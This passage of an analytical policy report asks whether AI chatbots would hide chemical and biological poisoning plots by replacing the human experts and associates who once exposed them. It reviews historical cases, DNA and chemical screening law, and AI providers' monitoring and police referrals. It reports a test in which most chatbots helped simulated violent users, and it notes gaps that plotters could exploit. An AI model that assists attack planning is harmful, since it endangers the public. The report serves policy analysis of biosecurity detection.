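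AI would have been a poor substitute for the skilled accomplices in the older murders, because the physicians in Russia and India supplied the toxin and the bacteria themselves. It would also have been a poor substitute for Rauf Ahmad, the microbiologist al-Qaeda sent to Europe to acquire materials, because a chatbot can't visit other microbiologists' laboratories. None of these three men reported the plot he was helping with, so the authorities would have lost no warning if AI had replaced him.

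AI could also increase the harm an undiscovered plot could do without changing the chance of discovery. The two chemists whom insurgents recruited in Iraq do not appear to have exposed the network, but an AI model might have corrected the mistakes that made its effort fail.

Even with an excellent chatbot, the founders of R.I.S.E., the Chicago group, would have recruited others, because they wanted people to survive the attack with them.

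| Case | What the plotter wanted from others | What exposed the plot | Would AI have removed that? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R.I.S.E., 1972 | Fellow survivors | Two recruits told the police | No |
| Chanslor, 1982 | Advice and poison | The author he consulted told the police | Possibly, though he still needed poison |
| Al-Qaeda, 1999–2001 | A scientist who could acquire bacteria and equipment | Letters and files found after the invasion | Probably not |
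| Sydney, 2017 | Direction and instructions | A foreign warning about the aircraft bomb | Probably not |
| Castrop-Rauxel, 2023 | Advice, perhaps also encouragement | Reported surveillance of a chat | Probably |
| Gujarat, 2025 (alleged) | Instructions, weapons and a position | A confidential tip-off | Probably not |

These cases cannot show what share of future plots AI would hide, because most date from before chatbots, when anyone who wanted to discuss poison had to talk to another person. Someone starting today may never look for a handler. The Castrop-Rauxel case may therefore be a better guide to future plots than its single row in the table suggests.

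### Skill that needs practice

One objection to the substitution argument is that somebody still has to perform the procedure an adviser explains. The Cambridge trial supports this objection for 2025 models, because almost all participants failed with or without AI. Danzig's remarks on Aum Shinrikyo suggest that the objection is stronger for pathogens than for poisons, which make up most of the recorded cases.

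A plotter who lacks hands-on skill can recruit someone who has it or try to acquire it by practicing. Recruiting creates a witness who understands the plan. Practicing alone avoids this, but it takes time and materials and can injure the plotter. If AI makes practice more productive by explaining what went wrong, some plotters will no longer need a skilled accomplice, even though AI can't do the physical work for them. The need for skill limits what plotters can achieve more reliably than it forces them to confide in anyone.

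People with some training stand to benefit most from AI assistance. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighboring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Someone like Yazid Sufaat, whose laboratory experience was limited to routine tests, is more likely than a complete beginner to be able to use an AI model's advice. With that advice, he would be less likely to need help from someone like the institute employee who turned Sufaat down.

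### Plotters who would otherwise have given up

AI may also increase the number of plots. Some of the plotters in START's data gave up on their own, and many more may have lost interest without anyone noticing. Difficulty is one likely reason. A chatbot that keeps answering their questions could stop some of these people from giving up.

A little experimental evidence supports this. In the study of computer tasks, novices with AI felt significantly more confident than those without it, which was partly justified because they also did better. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models often gave incorrect advice, which suggests that a novice's confidence could exceed their ability in the lab. No participants in either study intended harm, so neither study measured whether AI encourages a would-be poisoner.

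An emboldened plotter who lacks skill may be easier to catch. He goes on to order materials and attempt production, when previously he would have stopped at reading, and so gives sellers and relatives chances to notice him that they would never have had. The effect on the totals can be confusing, as some made-up figures show. Suppose 100 plotters each consult an expert, place an order and confide in a friend, and that these steps independently expose 20, 10 and 30 percent of plots. The chance that at least one of them exposes a given plot is:

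1 − (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70) ≈ 50 percent

If AI replaces the expert, the chance falls to:

1 − (0.90 × 0.70) = 37 percent

| | Plots | Discovered | Undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | About 50 | About 50 |
| AI replaces the expert | 100 | 37 | 63 |
| AI also emboldens 50 more plotters | 150 | About 56 | About 94 |

In the last row, the police make more arrests than they did before AI, but they also miss nearly twice as many plots. Most of the increase in missed plots comes from the extra plotters, and less than a third comes from losing the expert as a witness. A rise in arrests would therefore be poor evidence that AI had left the old exposure points intact.

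Not all undiscovered plots succeed, and the newcomers would probably fail more often than the rest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely if a repeat of the Cambridge trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. That result is hypothetical, but the forecast implies that they thought much of the danger depended on things other than a novice's success in the laboratory.

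## Which exposure points would remain if a plotter used AI?

Most of the exposure points in the historical cases would remain if the plotter had used AI, because he would still have to receive deliveries, work somewhere others might notice, and rely on recruits who might become frightened and expose him. AI could still weaken some of them, because a plotter who knows more may order different things, and one who confides in a chatbot may say less to the people around him.

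### What AI advice changes about a purchase

Technical advice would not have kept Larry Wayne Harris from being discovered after he telephoned about a late delivery, or Birch and Cahoon after their invoice reached the firm they had impersonated.

The test is less conclusive for buyers of finished toxins, such as Edward Bachner, Ryan Chamberlain and Mohammed Ali. Someone able to make a toxin would need materials and a place to work instead of a seller, which would give other people different, and probably less obvious, chances to notice him. The Cambridge trial is weak evidence of how much a late-2026 model could help an untrained person make a poison.

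Selling a chemical can expose a plotter, just as buying one can. In 2008 Jeffrey Detrixhe, a Texan, tried to sell a drum of sodium cyanide to an FBI informant during an investigation of a white supremacist group. According to the National Academies, he admitted having second thoughts because the buyer would probably use it for a bad purpose. Nobody has publicly explained how he got the cyanide. AI could not have guaranteed that his buyer wasn't an informant.

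### Checks on pathogens and synthetic DNA

Whether an order leads to a report depends partly on the law. The strictest US checks, which grew out of Harris's order, cover listed pathogens and toxins. The Federal Select Agent Program requires laboratories to register, and the FBI screens the people who will have access to a listed agent. With some exemptions, officials must also approve a transfer before the supplier ships it, so the government learns of the order in advance and does not depend on an employee noticing an odd telephone call. Registered laboratories must also report thefts and losses.

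A plotter who used AI would still need a registered laboratory and have to pass an FBI check to order listed agents. Those checks would not catch someone who used a common laboratory culture, as the Rajneeshees did, or an organism collected from nature.

Synthetic DNA is a newer concern. Companies make it from a sequence the customer sends, and a laboratory can also buy a benchtop machine that makes it on site. Screening an order means comparing the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checking who the customer is.

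The White House issued a national screening policy on November 5, 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the security nonprofit NTI, explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from approved suppliers. An approved supplier must send its orders to a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The screener reports flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concerns it cannot resolve. Benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorized. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

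Suppliers must also keep screening records and their exchanges with customers for at least eight years, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* argues that investigators could use these records to trace a threat that had passed the initial check, and that buyers who know this are less likely to misuse DNA. But a record found after an attack would not have prevented it.

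The policy takes effect in stages and will not apply in full until October 2027. Even then it will not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Most of the plotters in the historical cases had no research grant, so the policy would not have required a supplier to check them. Many of the largest suppliers already screen orders voluntarily, and two bills in Congress would require screening across the whole market. NTI wants Congress to combine the bills and pass the combined version early in its next term.

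Biosecurity specialists welcomed the policy but pointed to its limits. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese newspaper report (王, 2026), Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do its part. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said screening was only one of many measures, since synthetic DNA is not the only route to a dangerous pathogen.

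Published audits have also found gaps, including test orders that suppliers filled but screening should have stopped. Such an audit shows what a supplier would ship but doesn't show whether a novice could use it. The government previously relied mainly on screeners' and suppliers' own assurances, but NIST will now test them. According to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, hopes that by 2030 more than 80 percent of providers will screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. These targets imply that Sentinel Bio thinks the industry currently falls short.

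Britain published guidance in 2024 on screening both customers and the sequences they order, but suppliers have no legal duty to follow it. In the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report from July, the government promises to decide within 12 months whether to put screening into law. One option would require suppliers to verify that customers are legitimate and report red flags to the authorities, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

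The EU has proposed a common rule on screening in its draft Biotech Act. The text, published by the Council of the European Union, describes national rules as "divergent or absent." The act would create screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still listed it as a proposal in April 2026. Ministers later agreed a negotiating position on a companion law, which covers genetically modified microorganisms, according to ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive* (2026). There is no sign that the screening duties have taken effect.

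These national differences may narrow without a treaty. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep selling to American customers.

No order for synthetic DNA exposed any of the plots described here. Screening such orders would not have detected a purchase of castor beans. It protects mainly against more ambitious plots, which AI might make more common.

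### Checks on chemicals

Most recorded plots involved chemicals, but the law gives chemical sellers less information for judging a buyer than it gives sellers of biological agents, because a government cannot require a background check for every product a hardware store sells.

Britain has the broadest reporting duty of the three jurisdictions. Under the Poisons Act, members of the public need a license to buy the most dangerous listed substances. Sellers, including online marketplaces, must report suspicious transactions involving those substances and a longer list of others, as well as thefts and significant losses. They must report a transaction when they have reasonable grounds for suspicion, for example because the customer cannot explain what the substance is for. AI advice might help a customer give a better explanation, so relying on the customer's explanation is less dependable than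 requiring a license.

The duty does not cover castor beans, as the Southport case showed, and the government has not yet decided on new controls for plant sources of toxins.

A 2019 EU regulation requires businesses and online marketplaces to report suspicious transactions to a national contact point within 24 hours. But the EU wrote it to keep the ingredients of homemade explosives away from terrorists, and it covers a poison only if the same chemical is on its list of those ingredients. A seller in the EU may therefore have no legal duty to report an odd order from someone planning a poisoning.

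The main US program focused more on the places that hold dangerous chemicals than on the people who buy them. The Department of Homeland Security set up this program, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, in 2007, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. High-risk facilities had to report their holdings of listed chemicals, follow a security plan and admit inspectors. These measures make chemicals harder to steal and losses easier to notice.

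Congress let the program's authority expire on July 28, 2023. CISA, which ran the program, states in *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* that it can no longer require reports, inspect facilities or enforce security plans. It encourages facilities to keep up their security and offers voluntary help. Four months after the lapse, Murray wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the country had no regulatory chemical security program for the first time in 15 years. The trade publisher 3E reports that leading members of both parties have shown interest in restoring the program, with support from industry groups and law enforcement agencies. Congress does not appear to have done so by late 2026.

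The lapse does not stop a company from calling the FBI, as the scientific supplier in the Aldawsari case did. But a facility that no longer has to account for its stock may take longer to discover a theft, and that delay would help a thief whether or not he used AI.

### Shared homes and workplaces

A plotter needs somewhere to make a poison, and many plotters have shared that place with other people. Daniel Milzman kept his ricin in a university dormitory. Douglas Baker's wife knew about the coffee can because she lived with him. An AI model could have answered both men's technical questions, but they would still have lived close to people who might notice the poison.

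Advice could affect how long the work takes, though. In an invented example, the people around a plotter have a 5 percent chance each week of noticing his work and reporting it. The chance that somebody reports him is:

1 − 0.95^(number of weeks)

This comes to about 40 percent over ten weeks. If better advice halves the time, the risk of exposure falls to about 23 percent. If he persists for 20 weeks because a chatbot encouraged him, when he would otherwise have given up, it rises to about 64 percent. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

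People who share a space with a plotter do not always report him, as happened with the hospital that threw out Steven Pera and with the parents of the Southport attacker. These failures did not depend on AI, so keeping plotters away from it would not have prevented them.

People who live alone and work at home largely escape this kind of exposure. In the past, some of them might have needed a skilled partner or time in someone else's laboratory. If AI can replace the partner, one fewer person would witness the plot, but only if the plotter already has the space and equipment he needs.

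### Accidents and unrelated searches

Poisons can injure the people who handle them, and leaks and smells can reach the neighbors. AI might prevent some accidents by giving better instructions, but it might also encourage less capable people to try, and they would be more likely to hurt themselves. There is no good count of plots exposed by accidental poisoning, so it is not possible to say which effect would be larger.

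For an accident to expose a plot, someone also has to identify its cause. The hospital that treated Roger Bergendorff did not discover his ricin, and complaints about smells near Aum Shinrikyo's buildings did not lead officials to the anthrax or the sarin in time.

AI advice has even less effect on searches prompted by unrelated crimes, such as the one that exposed Myron Tereshchuk. The National Academies doubt that he knew how to extract ricin from the materials agents found. They also warn against relying on such luck, since nothing public suggests that anyone had suspected him of terrorism.

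### People who share a home or a cause

Relatives and friends learn of plots because they are close to the plotter, and recruits like those of R.I.S.E. learn because he wants them to join. Neither kind of exposure depends on the plotter needing technical help.

Undercover agents also infiltrate groups based on a shared belief. In 1997 an agent of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, joined an anti-government group in Oregon undercover and identified James Bell, who was advocating attacks on the agency's staff. When the authorities arrested Bell, they found a significant amount of sodium cyanide, which the National Academies consider a minor part of what he was planning. Bell had joined the group for political reasons, so getting technical advice elsewhere would not have kept him out of it.

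Jarrett William Smith, a US Army soldier, became involved in a violent neo-Nazi network between 2017 and 2019 and later gave an undercover FBI employee instructions for chemical weapons. AI could make advisers like Smith unnecessary. But the FBI first heard about him because of social media comments about going to Ukraine to fight with a far-right military group. The National Academies note that nobody has made public how the comments reached the FBI. Smith was looking for comrades, and people looking for comrades have to reveal their views to strangers.

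A serious counterargument is that a chatbot can give a plotter company and an outlet for his anger, so he may feel less need to tell anyone else. He can talk to it at any time without frightening anyone or having the conversation repeated to a sister or roommate. If each person who knows has an independent 10 percent chance of reporting him, telling one person instead of three cuts his risk of being reported from about 27 percent to 10 percent.

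People who confide because they are in distress seem most likely to turn to a chatbot. Milzman's lawyers said he was depressed, and if that is why he showed a fellow student his ricin, he might have told a sympathetic chatbot first. People who want recruits or want to frighten someone seem less likely to do so. A chatbot also would not replace a witness like Colette Baker, whose husband had threatened her and kept the poison where she could get it.

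There is no published evidence that confiding in chatbots makes plotters confide less in people. Alexe argues that conversational AI is changing how people form violent intentions and how they can conceal early preparation. Her argument rests mainly on what chatbots can do and on the Gujarat plot, and she does not compare plotters who used AI with plotters who didn't. If the unconfirmed report that Ahmed Saiyed, the Gujarat plotter, consulted ChatGPT is true, he did so while also dealing with a handler abroad. That would be slight evidence against the idea that chatbots replace human contacts, but one case cannot settle the question. Researchers could test it better by comparing how many people knew about the plan in recent plots with and without a chatbot, once enough of those cases have detailed court records.

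### The main cases

The table applies the counterfactual test to 21 cases. AI advice would probably have left the decisive exposure point in place in 14 of them, weakened it in six and removed it in one. These judgments cover technical advice and companionship from a chatbot, but not what an AI provider might have noticed. The table includes only plots that were discovered, so the counts are not a forecast.

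| Case | Exposure point that mattered | Effect of AI advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| R.I.S.E., 1972 | Two recruits told the police | Left in place | The founders wanted fellow survivors |
| Chanslor, 1982 | The author he asked for help reported him | Weakened | AI could have replaced the advice but not the poison he wanted |
| Birch and Cahoon, 1984 | An invoice reached the firm they had impersonated | Left in place | They still had to order the bacteria |
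| Rajneeshees, 1985 | The leaders fell out and insiders talked | Left in place | The quarrel had nothing to do with technical knowledge |
| Minnesota Patriots Council, 1991–1992 | A friend and a wife went to the authorities | Left in place | Both knew through personal ties |
| Harris, 1995 | He telephoned about a late delivery | Left in place | He was asking about a parcel |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1995 | A fingerprint linked the cult to a kidnapping | Left in place | The cult had its own scientists, and the clue came from another crime |
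| Al-Qaeda, 1999–2001 | Letters and files turned up in Afghanistan | Left in place | Its microbiologist was reporting on attempts to acquire materials |
| Krar, 2003 | A parcel of forged documents went astray | Left in place | The mistake was unrelated to his cyanide |
| Tereshchuk, 2004 | Agents searched his home over extortion | Left in place | His threats prompted the search |
| Crocker, 2004 | An acquaintance went to the police | Left in place | He talked about his plans and wanted materials |
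| Bergendorff, 2008 | He fell ill and his cousin found the ricin | Possibly weakened | Better advice might have prevented the illness, if ricin caused it |
| Bachner, 2008 | An order for toxin, which the supplier probably reported | Possibly weakened | He might have tried to make a poison instead |
| Milzman, 2014 | A fellow student reported him | Possibly weakened | He might have confided in a chatbot |
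| Chamberlain, 2014 | The FBI traced purchases on an illicit market | Possibly weakened | He might have relied less on sellers of finished toxin |
| Ali, 2015 | He tried to buy ricin from an undercover agent | Possibly weakened | He might have tried to make it instead |
| Sydney, 2017 | A foreign agency warned of the aircraft bomb | Left in place | The cell took orders from Islamic State |
| Cologne, 2018 | Intelligence services connected a purchase with suspected militant links | Left in place | He had probably already learned from the internet and still needed materials |
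| Castrop-Rauxel, 2023 | A foreign agency reportedly read an online chat | Probably removed | He could have put the same questions to an AI model |
| Southport, 2024 | He mentioned poison to police, who did not follow it up | Left in place | He volunteered the remark and was not seeking advice |
| Gujarat, 2025 (alleged) | A confidential tip-off led police to his car | Probably left in place | He was collecting weapons from a militant network |

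## Could AI companies notice plots, and would that make up for what is lost?

AI providers can notice plots, and in 2026 at least two people in Florida faced criminal charges after a provider reported what they had typed. There appears to be no public case yet of a provider exposing a chemical or biological plot. Providers could make up for the loss of experts as witnesses only if they recognized enough plots and told someone who then acted. In the best-known case, OpenAI closed a user's account over violent conversations but did not tell the police, and eight months later the user carried out a mass shooting.

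### How a provider sees and reports a user

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that automated systems, including classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), scan what users write in ChatGPT for signs of violence, weapons development and other banned uses. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context and consider any pattern in the user's earlier behavior. They can dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others." Staff can refer a case even if the user has not named a target, a method and a time.

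OpenAI also has milder measures, including warnings and limits on access, and it lets users appeal (*Transparency & content moderation*). Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will soon be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on seriously harming someone.

Refusing a request or closing an account may deny a plotter help, but it does not expose the plot to anyone outside the company. A company that closes an account without reporting it acts much like the Chicago hospital that threw out Steven Pera.

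American law leaves the decision largely to the company. The Stored Communications Act permits a provider to disclose a user's data voluntarily in an emergency but sets no safety standard the provider must follow, according to 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese technology report. OpenAI has at least published, in general terms, its threshold for reporting users to the police. Anthropic reported two conversations to the police within six weeks, one of them over an alleged threat to its chief executive, without having published a threshold for such reports, according to Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026).

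OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Constantin. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how many referrals were justified or whether any concerned poison. OpenAI plans to publish its first report on violence prevention in early 2027.

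Referrals differ from police requests for data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 146 government requests for the content of conversations and 28 emergency requests between January and June 2026. In those cases an agency was already interested in someone, so the chats could supply evidence but probably did not expose a plot.

### The Strasbourg arrest

On April 3, 2026, a French police tactical unit arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg. He had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent, according to Particle.news' *FBI Flag of ChatGPT Threat Leads to RAID Arrest in Strasbourg*. The FBI had alerted the French authorities through Pharos, a government portal for reporting illegal online content.

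Police searched his home and found no weapon. Prosecutors dropped the case because he had done nothing except ask an AI model questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems, and doctors admitted him to a hospital against his will when he left custody.

It is not clear who noticed him first. Particle.news credits the FBI with detecting the exchange but also cites OpenAI's referral policy as a likely explanation. It is more plausible that OpenAI reported it, since the FBI does not ordinarily see what a man in France types into ChatGPT. If so, the public account credits the FBI for a warning that came from OpenAI. Sellers and relatives who give warnings are often left out of public accounts in the same way.

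The case shows that a warning from overseas can reach a local police force before anyone is hurt. Whether the warning was correct is less clear. As far as anyone could establish, the police did not stop a plot, but they found a man who may have needed help. They also sent a tactical unit to arrest him, though he had committed no crime that prosecutors could charge.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

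On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself.

OpenAI had identified the Canadian school shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 through its efforts to detect "furtherance of violent activities," according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, writes that automated systems had flagged conversations describing scenarios of gun violence. The company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), decided the activity did not meet its threshold for doing so, and banned the account.

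Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice president, later said the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning," according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. The lawsuits allege that several employees recommended contacting the Canadian police and that the company's leaders chose only to deactivate the account, according to Varga (2026) in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*. No court has yet tested those allegations.

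After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the RCMP had announced her name, according to CP24's *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account after ban* (2026). OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the shooting.

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). By September there were 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). The company asked the American court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that courts in British Columbia should hear them (Weichel 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Days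 later the province sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities (Moon 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

OpenAI's software found the account and employees considered it, but in June 2025 they failed to report it. OpenAI has since said that under its revised rules it would refer the same account to the police.

Nobody can say whether a report would have prevented the shooting. The RCMP would have had eight months to act, but they would have had to judge how dangerous a teenager was from her conversations with a chatbot. In Southport, even when Axel Rudakubana told two officers in person that he had thought about poison, nobody followed it up. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that a coroner's inquest will examine the role of AI, how the shooter got her weapons, and whether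 public services failed.

### Threats are easier to recognize than technical questions

Darren Zhou, a former financial analyst in Florida, told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on *USA Today*. The woman had saved threatening messages he had sent her. Deputies arrested him in May 2026, and in August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

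In the other Florida case, a woman faces a felony charge after telling Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, about her violent ideas, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026).

Zhou had named a victim and a deadline. William Chanslor was about as explicit when he told John Minnery whom he wanted to poison, and an AI provider that received the same message today would probably report him. Someone who asks only how a toxin works might be a student, a novelist or a poisoner. The European scientists apparently found it hard to recognize that Rauf Ahmad was working for al-Qaeda as a microbiologist, and a provider could find it just as hard.

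An imminent-harm threshold also fits chemical and biological plots poorly, because a plotter who is still learning may be months from an attack. OpenAI forbids using its tools to develop weapons, however distant the danger, so it could close such a person's account early. But its published criteria do not commit it to reporting the person to the police at that point.

AI companies might never tell the police about some users who confide in a chatbot about poison. OpenAI explained in an earlier statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, that it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. If Daniel Milzman had told a chatbot that he meant to kill himself, instead of showing a fellow student his ricin, the provider might have offered him a crisis line and told nobody.

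Providers have also missed violent users, or at least there is no public sign that they reported them. Varga lists attackers who consulted chatbots beforehand, including a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, who used ChatGPT during six months of preparation before stabbing three classmates. The list includes only people who attacked or tried to, so it would leave out anyone a provider had helped to stop earlier. Varga argues that such conversations gave counterterrorism agencies nothing to act on, and that providers have no established channel for warning them. He has a commercial interest in the problem because his company makes software that monitors conversations with AI. The Florida cases show that warnings can get through, but there is no general requirement for providers to send them.

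Companies' models also differ in how they respond to danger. Researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten popular chatbots by posing as users interested in violence. Security Management reports that eight of them gave help in more than half of their responses. The test did not measure whether the companies' staff noticed the testers, but a company whose model readily helps with an attack may not be watching closely for one.

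### The problem of false alarms

A provider has so many users that even a very accurate system would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose a billion people use a chatbot, ten of them are planning a poison attack, and the system flags all ten. It also wrongly flags one in every 100,000 other users, which makes 10,000 false flags. The share of flagged users who are plotters is:

10 ÷ (10 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1 percent

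| Rate of false flags | False flags among a billion users | Share of flagged users who are plotters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 1% |

These figures are invented, but the number of users is realistic. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of them had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, which comes to 1.2 million people.

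An AI provider that flags a thousand harmless users for every plotter is in about as bad a position as a castor seed seller who reports every evasive customer. But the provider has much more information. A seed order consists of a name, an address and a product, while a conversation may run for weeks and include the person's reasons. Staff can read it before deciding whether to contact the police.

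If the reviewers dismiss 99 percent of the false flags and keep nine of the ten plotters, they will refer 109 people, of whom about 8 percent are plotters. Police could probably cope with eleven mistaken inquiries for every real plot if each meant a phone call or a visit, but eleven tactical raids would be harder to justify. The reviewers would also miss one plotter, and lowering their threshold to catch him would mean referring more harmless people.

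Referrals may also change what people tell a chatbot. 虎嗅网 raises the concern that users who fear being watched will censor themselves, and that people who need help will go unnoticed as a result. Publicity about arrests could also make plotters more guarded, so a provider's detection rate may fall once such cases are well known.

### How the chances combine

For three independent exposure points, the overall chance of discovery is:

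1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Here p₁ is the chance that an order exposes the plot, p₂ the chance that a request to an expert does, and p₃ the chance that an associate does. The table uses invented values of 30 percent for orders, 20 percent for experts and 40 percent for associates to illustrate how the chances combine.

| Situation | Calculation | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Orders, experts and associates | 1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6) | 66% |
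| AI replaces the experts | 1 − (0.7 × 0.6) | 58% |
| Associates' chance also falls to 20 percent | 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) | 44% |
| AI replaces the experts, but the provider notices 20 percent of plots | 1 − (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8) | 66% |
| The provider notices 20 percent, but associates' chance has fallen to 20 percent | 1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8) | 55% |

Losing the experts lowers the chance that a plot is exposed by only eight percentage points, because sellers and associates would have caught many of the same plots. An AI provider that notices plots as often as the experts did would fully make up for that loss. If plotters also confide in a chatbot instead of their friends, the provider has to notice 40 percent of plots to bring the chance back to 66 percent. That would be hard for a company that sees only text, although the text would then include what plotters used to tell their friends.

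### What the calculation leaves out

The chances of being exposed by a seller, an expert or an associate are rarely independent. Someone who is careless with a seller is probably careless with friends too, and a secretive person may give nothing away to anyone. Suppose half of all plotters are never exposed by any of the three, and the other half are exposed by each twice as often as in the first row of the table. The average chance of exposure by each is unchanged, but the combined chance is 48 percent instead of 66. Losing the experts then lowers it by about two points, because sellers or associates nearly always expose the careless plotters anyway.

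In that situation, which plotters the provider notices matters more than how many. If it notices 40 percent of the careless ones and none of the careful ones, the chance goes back to 48 percent. If it notices 20 percent of each, the chance rises to 57 percent, higher than before AI replaced the experts. A provider would therefore be most valuable if people who are guarded with everyone else speak freely to a chatbot. Zhou was not guarded with everyone else, since he had also threatened his victim directly.

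Evidence from one exposure point can also make evidence from another more useful. Zhou's messages to ChatGPT and his messages to the woman supported each other, as did the order for castor seeds and the suspected links to Islamic State in the Cologne case. A weak warning from an AI provider might be worth pursuing if a seller had separately reported the same person, but only if both reports reached the same office.

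The formula also assumes that someone acts on every signal. If a provider notices 20 percent of plots, reports half of those, and the police deal effectively with half of the reports, the provider helps stop only 5 percent of plots. The combined chance without experts is then about 60 percent, barely above the 58 percent without a provider. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI noticed the user, but its contribution would have to be counted as zero in the formula.

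Restoring the original chance of discovery would also not be enough if AI emboldened more people to try. If the number of plots rose from 100 to 130, the chance of discovery would have to rise from 66 to about 74 percent to keep the number of undiscovered plots the same. But chatbots that refuse to help might deter some people, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. AI companies also cannot notice plots by people who run models on their own computers.
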